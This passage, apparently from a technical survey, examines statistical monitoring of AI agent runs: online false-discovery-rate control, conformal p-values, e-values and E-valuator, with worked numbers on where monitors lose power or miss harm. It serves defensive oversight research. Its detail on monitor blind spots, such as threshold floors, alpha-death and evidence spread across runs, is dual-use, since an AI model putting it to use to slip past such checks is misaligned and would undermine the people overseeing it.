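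Some of this loss of power is unavoidable. To catch all 10 harmful runs while keeping false alarms to 10% of all alarms, any monitor needs a false alarm rate of about one in a million. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful runs follow bell curves of equal width, and harmful runs score three standard deviations higher on average. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch 46% of harmful runs, but a rate of one in a million would catch only 4%. Rebjock and colleagues distinguish this difficulty, which affects every method of FDR control, from alpha-death, which comes from how online algorithms allocate their budget.

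Piggybacking is the opposite problem. Many alarms in a short time build up a large budget, which later allows alarms based on weak evidence. After 50 alarms in a row, the LORD++ threshold in the example above would be about 0.018, nearly seven times its starting value. If an attack causes 900 true alarms, the next 100 could all be false without pushing the overall share of false alarms above 10%, so the people on duty after the attack might see nothing but false alarms.

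Ramdas and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which most null hypotheses were false, followed by 1,000 in which most were true. Soon after the switch, the share of recent alarms that were false rose sharply under LORD++.

The budget grows after every alarm, true or false, because the algorithm has no labels to tell them apart. This is a particular concern for agents because a new tool can make harmless runs look unusual. The resulting false alarms loosen the threshold for later runs, which can cause more false alarms.

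*Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026) describes both problems as well documented and points to another remedy, structure-adaptive sequential testing. This method uses local patterns in the data to estimate the chance that each alarm is false. An alarm that is probably false then reduces the budget instead of increasing it. However, Robertson and colleagues note that the method controls the FDR only asymptotically, and only if its statistical model is right.

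### Giving old alarms less weight

Ramdas and colleagues address piggybacking by reducing the weight of old alarms. They choose a number δ slightly below 1 and multiply the weight of every past alarm by δ at each new test. With δ = 0.99, an alarm counts for 0.37 after 100 tests and almost nothing after 1,000. The decaying-memory FDR is the expected value of V_δ / max(R_δ, 1), where V_δ is the weighted number of false alarms and R_δ is the weighted number of all alarms.

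In the same simulation, a version of LORD++ with δ = 0.99 greatly reduced the spike in false alarms and lost little power. But it didn't prevent alpha-death. In a second simulation, where 1% of the null hypotheses were false, it ran out of budget and made no more discoveries. Ramdas and colleagues let the algorithm stop testing until the weight of its old alarms had faded, then restart with a new budget.

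A security monitor can't easily take such a break. Rebjock and colleagues object that it would miss even the most obvious anomalies while it waited. They add that no theorem shows the FDR is still controlled after the restart.

Their alternative is a threshold that never falls below a fixed floor. They replace the denominator with R_δ + η, where η is a small positive number, and call the expected value of V_δ / (R_δ + η) the smoothed FDR. To control it, the weighted sum of past thresholds must be at most α(R_δ + η). When there have been no recent alarms, R_δ is close to zero and the limit is αη. A constant threshold c adds up to at most c / (1 − δ) once the weights are applied, so the monitor can always afford

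c = α × η × (1 − δ).

The full threshold of their algorithm, DecayLORD, is

α_t = αη × max(γ_t, 1 − δ) + α × Σ δ^(t − τ_j) γ_(t − τ_j),

where the sum runs over past alarms. The first term provides the floor and the second raises the threshold for a while after each alarm. The monitor can therefore still detect an anomaly after any number of quiet runs, provided that its p-value is below the floor.

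### What the floor costs

With α = 0.1, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, the floor is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001. At that level, a million harmless runs produce about 1,000 false alarms, as many as with the fixed threshold in the earlier example.

If the stream contains no anomalies, all of those alarms are false, but the smoothed FDR stays below 0.1. Right after an isolated false alarm, V_δ and R_δ are both 1, so the ratio is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. After 100 more runs, the ratio is 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.27, and it keeps falling until the next alarm, which comes about 1,000 runs after the previous one on average. The ratio averages about 0.07 over all runs.

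A low smoothed FDR may therefore mean only that false alarms are rare relative to the algorithm's memory. The ordinary FDR on such a stream approaches 1, because any threshold with a fixed floor eventually produces a false alarm. No choice of δ removes this conflict between FDR control and a finite average run length.

The choice of δ has a much larger effect on the number of false alarms than the 10% target suggests. For α = 0.1, η = 1 and a million harmless runs a day, the floor alone gives:

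| δ | Effective memory | Floor | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 runs, or 9 seconds | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 runs, or 14 minutes | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 runs, or one day | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

With a memory of one day, the limit means roughly what an operator would expect. It still allows up to 0.1 false alarms for each true one, so 10 true alarms a day would come with about one false alarm. But between alarms the threshold would be close to one in 10 million, and the monitor could miss most of the harm. As with a fixed threshold, an operator who wants more power has to accept more false alarms, in this case by shortening the memory.

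### Simulations and server data

Rebjock and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated streams of 20,000 observations, with a target of 0.1 and δ = 0.99. They varied the share of anomalies from one in 10,000 to 90% and generated 100 streams for each share. As anomalies became rare, LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS lost nearly all their power, and their FDR was low only because they raised hardly any alarms. The versions with decaying memory still detected a substantial fraction of anomalies and controlled the decaying-memory FDR.

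However, their ordinary precision fell, as Rebjock and colleagues acknowledge. When one point in 10,000 is anomalous, a stream contains two anomalies on average, and with η = 1 the floor alone would cause about 20 false alarms.

The researchers also used the Server Machine Dataset, which contains measurements from computer servers. They fitted a bell curve to the recent values of each measurement to compute p-values, then took the smallest p-value at each moment. None of the algorithms kept the ordinary FDR close to its target, although they controlled the decaying-memory FDR much more accurately. The decaying-memory algorithms had more power at low targets.

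These data are a weak test of the FDR guarantee because the p-values may not be valid. If a server had 20 independent measurements, the smallest p-value would be below 0.001 about 2% of the time even with nothing wrong. Anomalies were also common in the dataset, occurring at 4.16% of moments. Rebjock and colleagues warn that public datasets often contain unrealistically many anomalies.

In an appendix, Rebjock and colleagues compare their algorithms with a fixed threshold on simulated data. Across different settings, the algorithms and the fixed threshold give much the same precision for a given share of anomalies detected. The versions without decaying memory detect fewer anomalies at the same precision over part of the range. So in this test, adjusting the threshold online separated anomalies from normal observations no better than keeping it fixed. The advantage Rebjock and colleagues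 claim is instead that the operator can choose a precision target in advance, without labels.

That advantage holds when alarms are frequent enough for the decaying-memory FDR to resemble the ordinary one. A company whose harmful runs arrive in large bursts could control the decaying-memory FDR to limit false alarms during each burst. For isolated harmful runs, the result depends mostly on the floor the operator chooses, and a fixed threshold works as well with fewer settings. Rebjock and colleagues leave open how to choose δ and the γ sequence, and expect both to affect performance noticeably.

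### P-values from a calibration set

The algorithms need p-values that remain accurate at very low thresholds. One way to get low p-values is to fit a statistical model to scores from harmless runs, as in the server experiment. A model fitted to a few hundred runs can produce a p-value of one in a million, but only by extrapolating. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve whose true standard deviation is 10% larger than the model's estimate. Harmless runs will then get p-values below one in a million about eight times as often as they should.

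Robertson and colleagues show how such errors affect the FDR. If p-values for harmless behavior fall below each level at most 1 + ε times as often as they should, the FDR bound rises from α to α(1 + ε). A 20% error raises a 10% bound to 12%, and an eightfold error raises it to 80%.

Conformal p-values avoid the need for a model. They use the ranking described earlier: with calibration scores C_1 to C_n and a new score S,

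p = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least S) / (n + 1).

As with a calibrated threshold, harmless runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and S can be a run's highest score.

But a conformal p-value cannot be below 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration runs, however extreme the score. Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that this can make it impossible to reject any hypothesis. With 999 calibration runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. In the LORD++ example, the threshold is 0.0027 for the first run but already 0.0006 for the second, so unless the first run triggers an alarm, the monitor will never raise one. With 99,999 calibration runs, it could raise its first alarm as late as run 209, which the company would reach in 18 seconds.

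This makes alpha-death much worse. Even with a perfect score, a monitor needs about 47,000 calibration runs to trigger the alarm at run 100 in the example, and about 1.4 million to trigger one at run 10,102. The decaying-memory floor of 0.001 requires only 999 calibration runs, but the floor for a memory of one day requires 9,999,999. Krönert and colleagues conclude that alpha-investing is difficult to use with conformal p-values because its power is low.

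Adding randomness removes the lower limit on p-values. A run that scores above all 999 calibration runs can then receive a random p-value between 0 and 0.001, which is still valid for a single test. But at a threshold of 0.000021, the monitor would flag such a run only about 2% of the time, however far it scored above the calibration runs. Deng and Fu prove that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores can make the p-values invalid. They conclude that randomization is not a general substitute for more calibration data.

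Krönert and colleagues instead set the current threshold by applying a modified Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to short stretches of the stream, with the size of the calibration set chosen to suit the length of each stretch. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024), which uses this procedure, finds that both the FDR and the share of missed anomalies are very sensitive to the size of the calibration set. The theory assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution, which agents that keep changing don't satisfy.

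Batch testing relaxes the limit on p-values only when there are many alarms. With 10,000 runs in a batch, 999 calibration runs and a 10% target, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, while the standard Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for k alarms is 0.1 × k / 10,000. The procedure must raise either no alarms or at least 100 in the batch, so it could detect a large attack but not a lone harmful run.

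### When p-values depend on one another

The FDR guarantee of LORD++ assumes that the p-values of harmless runs are independent, but agent runs often share a user, a codebase or a faulty tool. The onlineFDR documentation gives examples in which dependence breaks the guarantee. In one, each of 50 blocks of tests has 10 obvious anomalies followed by 200 normal observations with almost perfectly correlated scores. The FDR of LORD++ is then about 6.3%, against a target of 5%. It reaches 13.5% when each block has 50 normal observations and the γ sequence spends rewards faster.

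Rewards cause this excess. When correlated observations all have small p-values, one false alarm raises the threshold for the next observations, whose p-values are also likely to fall below it, so false alarms set off more false alarms. Not every kind of dependence has this effect. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations of medical trials with a shared control group, the p-values were positively correlated, but LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS kept the FDR within its limit.

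If each p-value depends only on the previous L, the algorithm can delay the reward for an alarm. Rebjock and colleagues wait L tests before raising the threshold, which is enough to control a decaying-memory version of the mFDR. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) shows that both algorithms can also control the ordinary FDR under positive, local dependence. According to the onlineFDR documentation, this essentially requires setting each threshold from results that are independent of the current p-value.

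The delay can be long when many agents work at once. If the company's million daily runs last half an hour each, about 21,000 are in progress at any time. If any of these could depend on one another, a reward would be delayed by about 21,000 tests, and the threshold would stay low during the first half hour of an attack.

A shared calibration set makes the p-values dependent in a way that no delay can remove, because an unlucky sample distorts every later p-value in the same direction. The effect shrinks as the calibration set grows. Deng and Fu show that, under suitable exchangeability conditions, randomized conformal p-values have a form of positive dependence under which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. The guarantees for LORD++ and SAFFRON don't extend to this form of dependence in general.

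An older algorithm, LOND, does tolerate it. LOND sets the threshold to β_t × (number of earlier alarms + 1), where the β values add up to α. It doesn't give recent alarms extra weight, and its thresholds become very low. With the default sequence and a 10% target, the threshold after a million runs and 10 alarms would be about three in 100 million.

To allow for any form of dependence, LOND also has to divide each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 14 after a million runs. A variant based on e-values, e-LOND, doesn't need this division.

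## Online false discovery control with e-values when alarms depend on each other

Runs of one company's agents usually share a model, a prompt template and a codebase, so they usually depend on each other. If a new template tells agents to delete temporary files, every run that uses it may score higher. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, list other causes of dependence, such as tests whose data overlap in time and sampling that depends on earlier results. They note that people often can't know in advance which kinds of dependence they will face, and designed e-LOND to control the FDR under all of them.

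LOND tolerates the positive dependence that a shared calibration set creates. But *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that positive dependence isn't established for several variants of conformal p-values, including those calibrated separately for each group. An operator who sets a threshold for each task type may therefore need a method that allows any form of dependence.

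### Why p-values cost more than e-values

LOND's division by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t guards against an unlikely pattern of dependence between alarms. Suppose a rule raises an alarm when a run's p-value is at most c × R, where R is the number of alarms including this one. A false alarm then adds 1/R to the share of alarms that are false. In the worst case, a harmless run's p-value falls below c only when there are no other alarms, between c and 2c only when there is one other, between 2c and 3c only when there are two, and so on. Each of these ranges has probability c, so the run adds c + c/2 + c/3 + … to the FDR instead of c.

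E-values prevent this because a harmless run's e-value can average at most 1, and larger values add more to that average. The matching rule raises an alarm when the e-value is at least 1/(cR). Suppose a harmless run's e-value equals 1/(ck) with probability q, and there are k alarms whenever it does. This adds q/k to the FDR and q/(ck) to the average e-value. The amount added to the FDR is c times the amount added to the average for every k, so the run can never add more than c to the FDR in total.

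### The e-LOND rule

e-LOND applies LOND's thresholds to e-values. With a γ sequence that again adds up to at most 1, it raises an alarm on run t when

e-value ≥ 1 / (α × γ_t × (alarms so far + 1)).

To see why this controls the FDR, consider a harmless run i with e-value E_i, and let A be the number of alarms before it. If the run triggers an alarm, there are at least A + 1 alarms from then on, so it adds at most 1/(A + 1) to the share that are false. The alarm also means that α γ_i (A + 1) E_i is at least 1. Multiplying the two shows that the run adds at most

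α γ_i (A + 1) E_i / (A + 1) = α γ_i E_i.

A harmless run that raises no alarm adds nothing. Since E_i averages at most 1, each harmless run adds at most α γ_i on average, and all harmless runs together add at most α on average. Averages can be summed even when the runs depend on one another, so the proof needs no other assumption.

Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 tests in which each result was correlated with its neighbors. e-LOND consistently had more power than r-LOND, the version of LOND that divides its p-value thresholds. It also had more power than a version of LORD that ignores recent results that might be dependent, once the window of possible dependence reached 150 to 250 tests. A company with 21,000 agent runs in progress at once would be far above that range.

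### How large an e-value the rule demands

The thresholds become very strict in a long stream. With α = 0.1 and no earlier alarms, a run needs the following e-value to trigger one:

| Run | γ_t proportional to 1/t² | Default sequence in onlineFDR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 180 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 billion | 2.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 16 trillion | 380 million |

A company with a million runs a day could instead restart the procedure every morning and give each run equal weight. The first alarm of the day would then need an e-value of 10 million, and the second 5 million.

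Long harmful runs can reach such e-values because evidence multiplies over the steps of a run. In the earlier betting example, where harmful runs are flagged on 40% of steps, wealth typically reaches $100 after about 15 steps, $10 million after about 52 and $1.6 billion after about 68. But the bet pays at most $4 per dollar at each step, so a run with fewer than 12 steps cannot reach $10 million, even if every step is flagged.

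### Spending the budget adaptively

e-LOND follows a spending plan that the operator fixes in advance. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, let the plan respond to past results. The name is short for e-value-based generalized alpha-investing. Their main algorithm, e-LORD, replaces α × γ_t in the rule with a fraction of whatever budget is left. The fraction grows slightly after each run without an alarm and shrinks after an alarm. Unlike in LORD, an alarm never refills the budget, although it still loosens the threshold through the factor "alarms so far + 1".

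This flexibility requires a stronger assumption. In e-LOND's proof, α γ_i is a fixed number. If it depends on earlier alarms, a harmless run's e-value must average at most 1 even given those alarms. Suppose a shared tool breaks on 1% of days, and harmless runs' e-values average 50 on those days and 0.5 on others. The overall average is 0.995, so e-LOND's guarantee holds (though most alarms on the days when the tool is broken may be false). But an early alarm makes it more likely that the tool is broken, and given that alarm, the next harmless run's e-value may average far more than 1, so e-LORD's guarantee doesn't cover this case.

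In simulations with 500 correlated tests, Zhang and colleagues found that e-LORD had much more power than e-LOND and kept the FDR within its 5% target. SAFFRON, which uses p-values, far exceeded the target. They also analyzed half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers over seven months that included five known disruptions, such as a snowstorm. With a 10% target, e-LORD flagged 47 half hours, four of them outside the known disruptions, while e-LOND flagged 33, two of them outside. The taxi analysis is weak evidence about dependence, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that the data were independent after removing trends and seasonal patterns.

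The operator also needs to know roughly how many tests there will be. With the settings from the taxi data and no alarms, e-LORD requires an e-value of about 370,000 at run 10,000, far below the 1.6 billion in the table. But by run 100,000 it has used nearly all of its budget and requires about 24 trillion, while e-LOND with the same 1/t² sequence requires about 160 billion.

Zhang and colleagues propose a version with decaying memory to counter alpha-death, but it only delays the problem. If old alarms lose 1% of their weight at each test, the formula still limits the sum of all thresholds over the monitor's lifetime to 100 × α, so the thresholds must eventually approach zero.

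### Reusing leftover evidence

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, gain power without the stronger assumption. They observe that e-LOND's proof requires only that the sum of γ_i times the average e-value, taken over all harmless runs, be at most 1. Individual e-values may therefore average more than 1, provided the sum does not. Numbers that satisfy this weaker condition are called online compound e-values.

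Their "donation" method uses this freedom to move leftover evidence from earlier runs to the current one. A run that triggered no alarm can give up as much as 1 from its e-value. A run that did trigger one can also give up as much as 1, but only from what it no longer needs to justify its alarm. If W is the total leftover evidence, weighted by γ, the e-value required for the next alarm falls by the fraction

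α × (alarms so far + 1) × W.

Since W can't exceed 1, the requirement falls by at most 10% before the first alarm when α = 0.1, which would help little in monitoring for rare harm. After many alarms, the requirement can fall too far. With 19 alarms and W = 0.5, it drops to zero, and the monitor would flag the next run even with no evidence against it. One more false alarm among 20 wouldn't break the FDR limit, but a reviewer would have no reason to read that run.

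The other method, online e-closure, checks every group of runs so far. It raises a new alarm only if, for each group, the combined evidence that the group includes a harmful run is at least 1/α times the share of all alarms that fall in the group. The method also dominates e-LOND under any dependence when the γ sequence never increases. But in tests with up to 3,000 hypotheses, its running time grew to around an hour, while the donation method took milliseconds.

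On the taxi data, e-LOND flagged 8 points inside the marked periods, online e-closure flagged 10 and donation flagged 16. But e-LOND flagged 31 such points in the test by Zhang and colleagues, presumably with different settings, so tuning can apparently matter more than the choice of algorithm. *SCORE* (2026) also recovers evidence beyond what an alarm needed, and its refund improves e-LORD as well as e-LOND.

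### When someone chooses the moment to look

Most online methods control the FDR at times fixed in advance, such as noon every day or after run 10,000. People often check the alarms when something catches their attention, and then the guarantee may not apply. Suppose an attack starts at an unpredictable moment each day. The first alarm is always false, and 99 true ones follow within a minute. At any fixed time, the expected share of false alarms is about 1% or less, but for a reviewer who checks as soon as the first alarm appears, it is 100%.

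Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024) show in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* that e-LOND's guarantee also holds for this reviewer. The share of alarms that are false is at all times at most α times the sum of γ_i E_i over all harmless runs. This bound therefore limits the expected value of the highest share ever reached, which they call the SupFDR. The donation and closure methods also control the SupFDR.

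Fischer and colleagues also propose online e-BH, which can go back and flag earlier runs. Suppose an operator spreads a 10% target equally over 10,000 runs, so the first alarm requires an e-value of 100,000. If two runs each reach 50,000, e-LOND flags neither. Online e-BH flags both when the second arrives, because two alarms require only 50,000 each. If the first run has already finished, the operator can no longer stop it but can still investigate it.

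Sometimes the evidence shows that harm occurred without showing where. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, give an example with five e-values: 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14. None reaches 20, the threshold for a single test at the 5% level. Their algorithm multiplies the e-values and, each time the product reaches 20, counts one more false null hypothesis and removes the largest e-value:

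1. After two runs the product is 5 × 4 = 20. At least one run is harmful, and the algorithm removes the 5.
2. After five runs the product of the rest is 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 14 = 22.4. At least two runs are harmful.

Both statements hold with 95% confidence, however long testing continues. This could help detect an attack spread over many slightly suspicious runs. Like e-LORD, this algorithm needs e-values that remain valid given earlier results.

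### Where the e-values come from

All these methods require a valid e-value for each run. The company can compute one from a calibration set by dividing the new run's score by the average score across the calibration runs and the new run. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) calls this the soft-rank e-variable. If scores are never negative and the runs are exchangeable, it averages 1, so e-LOND can use it even when every run shares the same calibration set. But it can't exceed the number of calibration runs plus one, so the company would need at least 9,999,999 calibration runs to reach the 10 million required for its first alarm of the day.

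Monitors that already produce p-values can convert them. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that any decreasing, nonnegative function works if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. A common choice is κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1. Averaging this over all κ avoids having to choose one. No valid conversion can give more than 1/p, and most give much less:

| p-value | Limit (1/p) | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.1 | Average over κ |
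|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 16 | 50 | 21 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 25,000 | 5,200 |

With the averaged conversion, a run needs a p-value of about three in 100 million to reach an e-value of 100,000. For the same alarm, LOND would require a p-value of only one in 100,000 under positive dependence, and r-LOND would require about one in a million at run 10,000. Xu and Ramdas show that r-LOND is e-LOND with a conversion designed for its thresholds, and they recommend it when only p-values are available. So e-values avoid the stricter thresholds needed under dependence only if they are computed directly from the data.

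Even specially designed conversions can fail. Xu and Ramdas built e-values from conformal p-values to select promising drugs, with a target FDR of 50%. e-LOND had the least power of the methods they compared, because its e-values were usually just below the required level. Randomly lowering that level fixed the low power and kept the FDR guarantee. A monitor that used random levels would sometimes flag one of two identical runs and not the other.

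For agents, the run itself is a more promising source of large e-values. Sadhuka and colleagues accumulate evidence from a monitor's score at each step, which can make an e-value very large without an equally large calibration set.

### Auditing a model for patterns of behavior

Google DeepMind researchers have applied these ideas to auditing, where the tester decides which questions to ask. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in other models' outputs, such as whether recipes are longer in French than in English. When the searching model decided for itself which patterns were real, at least 40% of those it reported were false, and for some methods nearly all were.

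The researchers then reserved half of each method's queries for fresh statistical tests, converted the p-values to e-values and selected findings with e-BH, the batch version of online e-BH. This brought the FDR down to around its 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Their own method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee. It sets its final threshold by the number of hypotheses it actually tested, not the largest number it could have tested. To keep this valid, the part of the system that chooses what to test next receives only coarse summaries of the evidence, not the model's outputs.

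An auditor can repeat a question until the evidence is strong and report the findings at the end. DISCO also assumes that, for a given input, the model's output doesn't depend on earlier queries, which is true of a fixed model. A live monitor gets one attempt at each run, must decide in time to prevent damage, and watches agents whose behavior may have changed since the previous run.

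## Accumulating evidence within one run with e-values

A monitor that judges a run by its highest score gives forty slightly suspicious steps no more weight than one, even though together they may be much stronger evidence of harm. An e-process can combine the evidence from all the steps. It also suits agents because the monitor can check it after every step without knowing how long the run will last.

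The gain can be large. Suppose the scores of separate steps are independent and normally distributed, and steps in harmful runs score half a standard deviation higher on average. Over 40 steps, a threshold on the highest score that flags 1% of harmless runs catches about 6% of harmful ones. An e-process that multiplies the evidence from every step and raises an alarm at 100 catches more than 60%, while also flagging at most 1% of harmless runs. Real scores don't fit these assumptions as neatly, and researchers disagree about how much of the gain remains in practice.

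### The density ratio behind E-valuator

E-valuator, a method from Sadhuka and colleagues, turns an existing monitor's scores into a test of this kind. The monitor scores each step, for instance by estimating the probability that the run will succeed. The null hypothesis is that the run will end with a correct answer. A false alarm is therefore an alarm on a successful run, and power is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm.

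Successful and failed runs tend to produce different sequences of scores. Let p_success(S_1, …, S_t) be the probability density of the first t scores in a successful run, and p_fail the same for a failed run. The evidence after step t is their ratio:

M_t = p_fail(S_1, …, S_t) / p_success(S_1, …, S_t).

The payoff of the earlier bet on flagged steps was also a ratio of two probabilities, but that bet assumed the same flag rate at every step. Here the ratio is for the whole sequence of scores, so the scores may depend on one another in any way. A low score adds little evidence if it only repeats information from the previous score.

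After each new score, the monitor multiplies M_t by the score's density in failed runs divided by its density in successful runs, both conditional on the earlier scores. In successful runs this factor averages 1, because averaging cancels the denominator and leaves the failed-run density, which integrates to 1. M_t is therefore an e-process, and Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate to α if the monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α. In failed runs, no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm.

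Nobody knows the two densities, but Bayes' rule offers a way around this. If g_t is the probability that a run with these scores succeeds, and π is the share of all runs that succeed, then

M_t = (1 − g_t) / g_t × π / (1 − π).

A classifier can estimate g_t from past runs with known outcomes. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate logistic regression for each step, using only the runs that reached that step. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, and after step 3 the classifier gives the current run a 30% chance of success. Then M_3 = 0.7/0.3 × 0.8/0.2 ≈ 9.3, just below the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. If the estimate falls to 25% after step 4, M_4 is 12 and the monitor raises an alarm.

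### Why the estimate needs a calibrated threshold

The 1/α guarantee applies to the true ratio. If a classifier gives a run a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 18%, the estimated ratio is about twice its true value, and the run can trigger an alarm with about half the required evidence. Separate classifiers may also be inconsistent with one another. Even if M_4 and M_5 each average 1 across successful runs, they may not keep the product structure, in which case a monitor that can stop at whichever value is larger has no guarantee.

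Sadhuka and colleagues therefore train the classifiers on half of the labeled runs and use the other half to set the threshold. They record the highest M_t in each successful run of the second half and apply the order-statistic method described earlier. To keep the overall false alarm rate within α, they aim for a rate of 0.9α and accept a 0.1α chance of setting the threshold too low. This takes at least 49 successful runs for a 10% target and about 10,200 for a 0.1% target, in addition to the runs that train the classifiers.

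With this change, the bound on false alarms comes entirely from the calibration runs, so it would hold for any score, whether or not M_t is close to a real e-value. Calibrated E-valuator is a fixed threshold on a more elaborate score, and it relies just as much on new runs resembling old ones.

### What E-valuator gained in its own tests

Sadhuka and colleagues used three agents and six datasets, three of math problems and three of other questions. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, called tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated their chance of success after each call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and its scores came from a process reward model, a model trained to judge individual steps of a solution. They used a fifth of the data for calibration.

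Among the methods that kept false alarms within the target, E-valuator had the highest power or tied for it on every dataset. On HotpotQA, with a target of 40%, the results were:

| Method | False alarm rate per run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |

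The third method lowers the threshold by a random amount at the end of the run, which would be valid if the ratio were the true one. It slightly exceeded its target here and also exceeded it on other datasets.

The gap between the first two rows overstates the benefit of accumulating evidence. The raw-score monitor raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, and it would presumably have caught more failures at a false-alarm rate of 31%. One likely reason it raised so few is that Claude Haiku gave its estimates as text, and language models often repeat a few round numbers. If many successful runs share the same worst score, the threshold has to flag all of them or none.

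Huang and colleagues had this problem with a version of their monitor that sorted runs into a few risk levels. With a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of 48 trained monitors never raised an alarm on the test data, because too many successful runs had reached the highest level. A ratio that combines several scores has fewer ties, so its threshold can be set to give a false alarm rate closer to the target.

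### A comparison that favored single thresholds

Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with single thresholds, using the same scores and calibration runs for both. They tested E-valuator with the 1/α threshold and with a calibrated threshold. On math problems, the calibrated version had about the same power as a single threshold with the same kind of high-confidence guarantee. A single threshold set by conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds only on average, caught more failures than the single threshold with the high-confidence guarantee.

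The uncalibrated version raised more false alarms than its bound allowed at targets of 5% and 10% when the monitored model was Mistral-7B, which solved only 26% of the problems. These extra false alarms partly explain why the uncalibrated version had the highest power at low targets. An operator would probably want a target at least this low, so the failure matters in practice.

Single thresholds also raised their alarms earlier, and on the math problems both versions of E-valuator took much longer.

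On harmful text, the method with the highest power differed between the two datasets. Single thresholds had the highest power on FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges scored by a model trained to detect harm as each word appeared. The calibrated E-valuator had the highest power on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try over several turns to provoke harmful answers. Llama Guard scored these conversations, and its scores separated harmful from harmless ones less well. E-valuator stayed within its false alarm target on both datasets.

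### What could explain the disagreement

The quality of the scores probably accounts for part of it. If one bad step is nearly conclusive, further evidence adds little. The monitors in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests were fairly weak. On average, they ranked a random successful run above a random failed one between 59% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The math scores that Schirmer and colleagues used were strong enough for a single threshold to catch most failures at a loose target. The contrast between FineHarm and the red-teaming data also fits this explanation, although two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

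The methods also differ in how they treat a step's position. A 60% chance of success may be normal at step 1 but worrying at step 10. A single threshold treats the two alike, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge, whereas E-valuator has a classifier for each step. On the MATH dataset, many of E-valuator's alarms came right after step 1, before evidence could accumulate across steps. In those cases the ratio worked as a threshold specific to step 1. A simpler monitor with a different threshold for each step might therefore provide some of the same advantage.

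Accumulation can also delay an alarm. In the bell-curve example, a step that scores five standard deviations above the harmless average would immediately exceed the threshold on the highest score. But the e-process is designed to detect many slightly raised scores, so this step multiplies the evidence by only about 11. After 20 ordinary steps, the evidence would typically fall to about 0.08, and the high-scoring step would raise it to only 0.9. A trained classifier could learn to give such a step more weight, but only if the failed runs in its training data contain similar steps.

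E-valuator may also treat a long run as evidence of failure. Its classifiers use only runs that are still going at step t, but the formula uses the success rate of all runs. If 90% of failed runs and 30% of successful ones reach step 10, M_10 will be 3 even when the scores contain no information. This evidence is legitimate while run lengths stay the same, but if users start giving the agent longer tasks, harmless runs will look more like failures.

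A run's length can be a strong sign of whether it fails. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), agents handled simulated customer requests, and the number of steps alone ranked a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time, though only 59% of the time on retail tasks. On a robot benchmark in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful runs stopped after a median of 13 planning steps while failed ones continued to 28, and the step count separated the two groups perfectly. The latter paper recommends comparing only runs that are still going at the same step. Neither study tested E-valuator, so it is unclear how much of its power comes from length.

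The two groups also measured delay differently. Sadhuka and colleagues counted steps. On MATH, with a target of 30%, E-valuator needed 5.5 steps on average to flag a failed run, and the alternatives needed at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues measured the fraction of the run completed before the alarm, and averaged it over only the failures each monitor caught.

An average like this can make a monitor look slower because it catches more failures. Suppose monitor A catches 50 of 100 failed runs, each at the halfway point. Monitor B catches the same 50 at the same point, and another 30 when they are 90% complete. A's average delay is 50% and B's is 65%, although B is never later than A. If missed runs counted as 100%, the averages would be 75% for A and 72% for B. Schirmer and colleagues do report that E-valuator caught more of the incorrect math solutions. But this effect can't explain the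 FineHarm result, where single thresholds caught more harmful answers and still flagged them earlier.

### When early signals don't last

Adding up weak signals helps only if early scores help predict how the run will end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this on agents that answered difficult questions by searching the web. They asked each agent for its confidence at every step and computed several measures of uncertainty from its word probabilities. At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence ranked a correct run above an incorrect one 85% of the time on average. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 60%.

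Combining earlier values barely helped. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure from 60% to 62%, and classifiers that combined five measures did no better than confidence alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, since confidence in an abandoned search reveals little about the final answer. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 changes per run.

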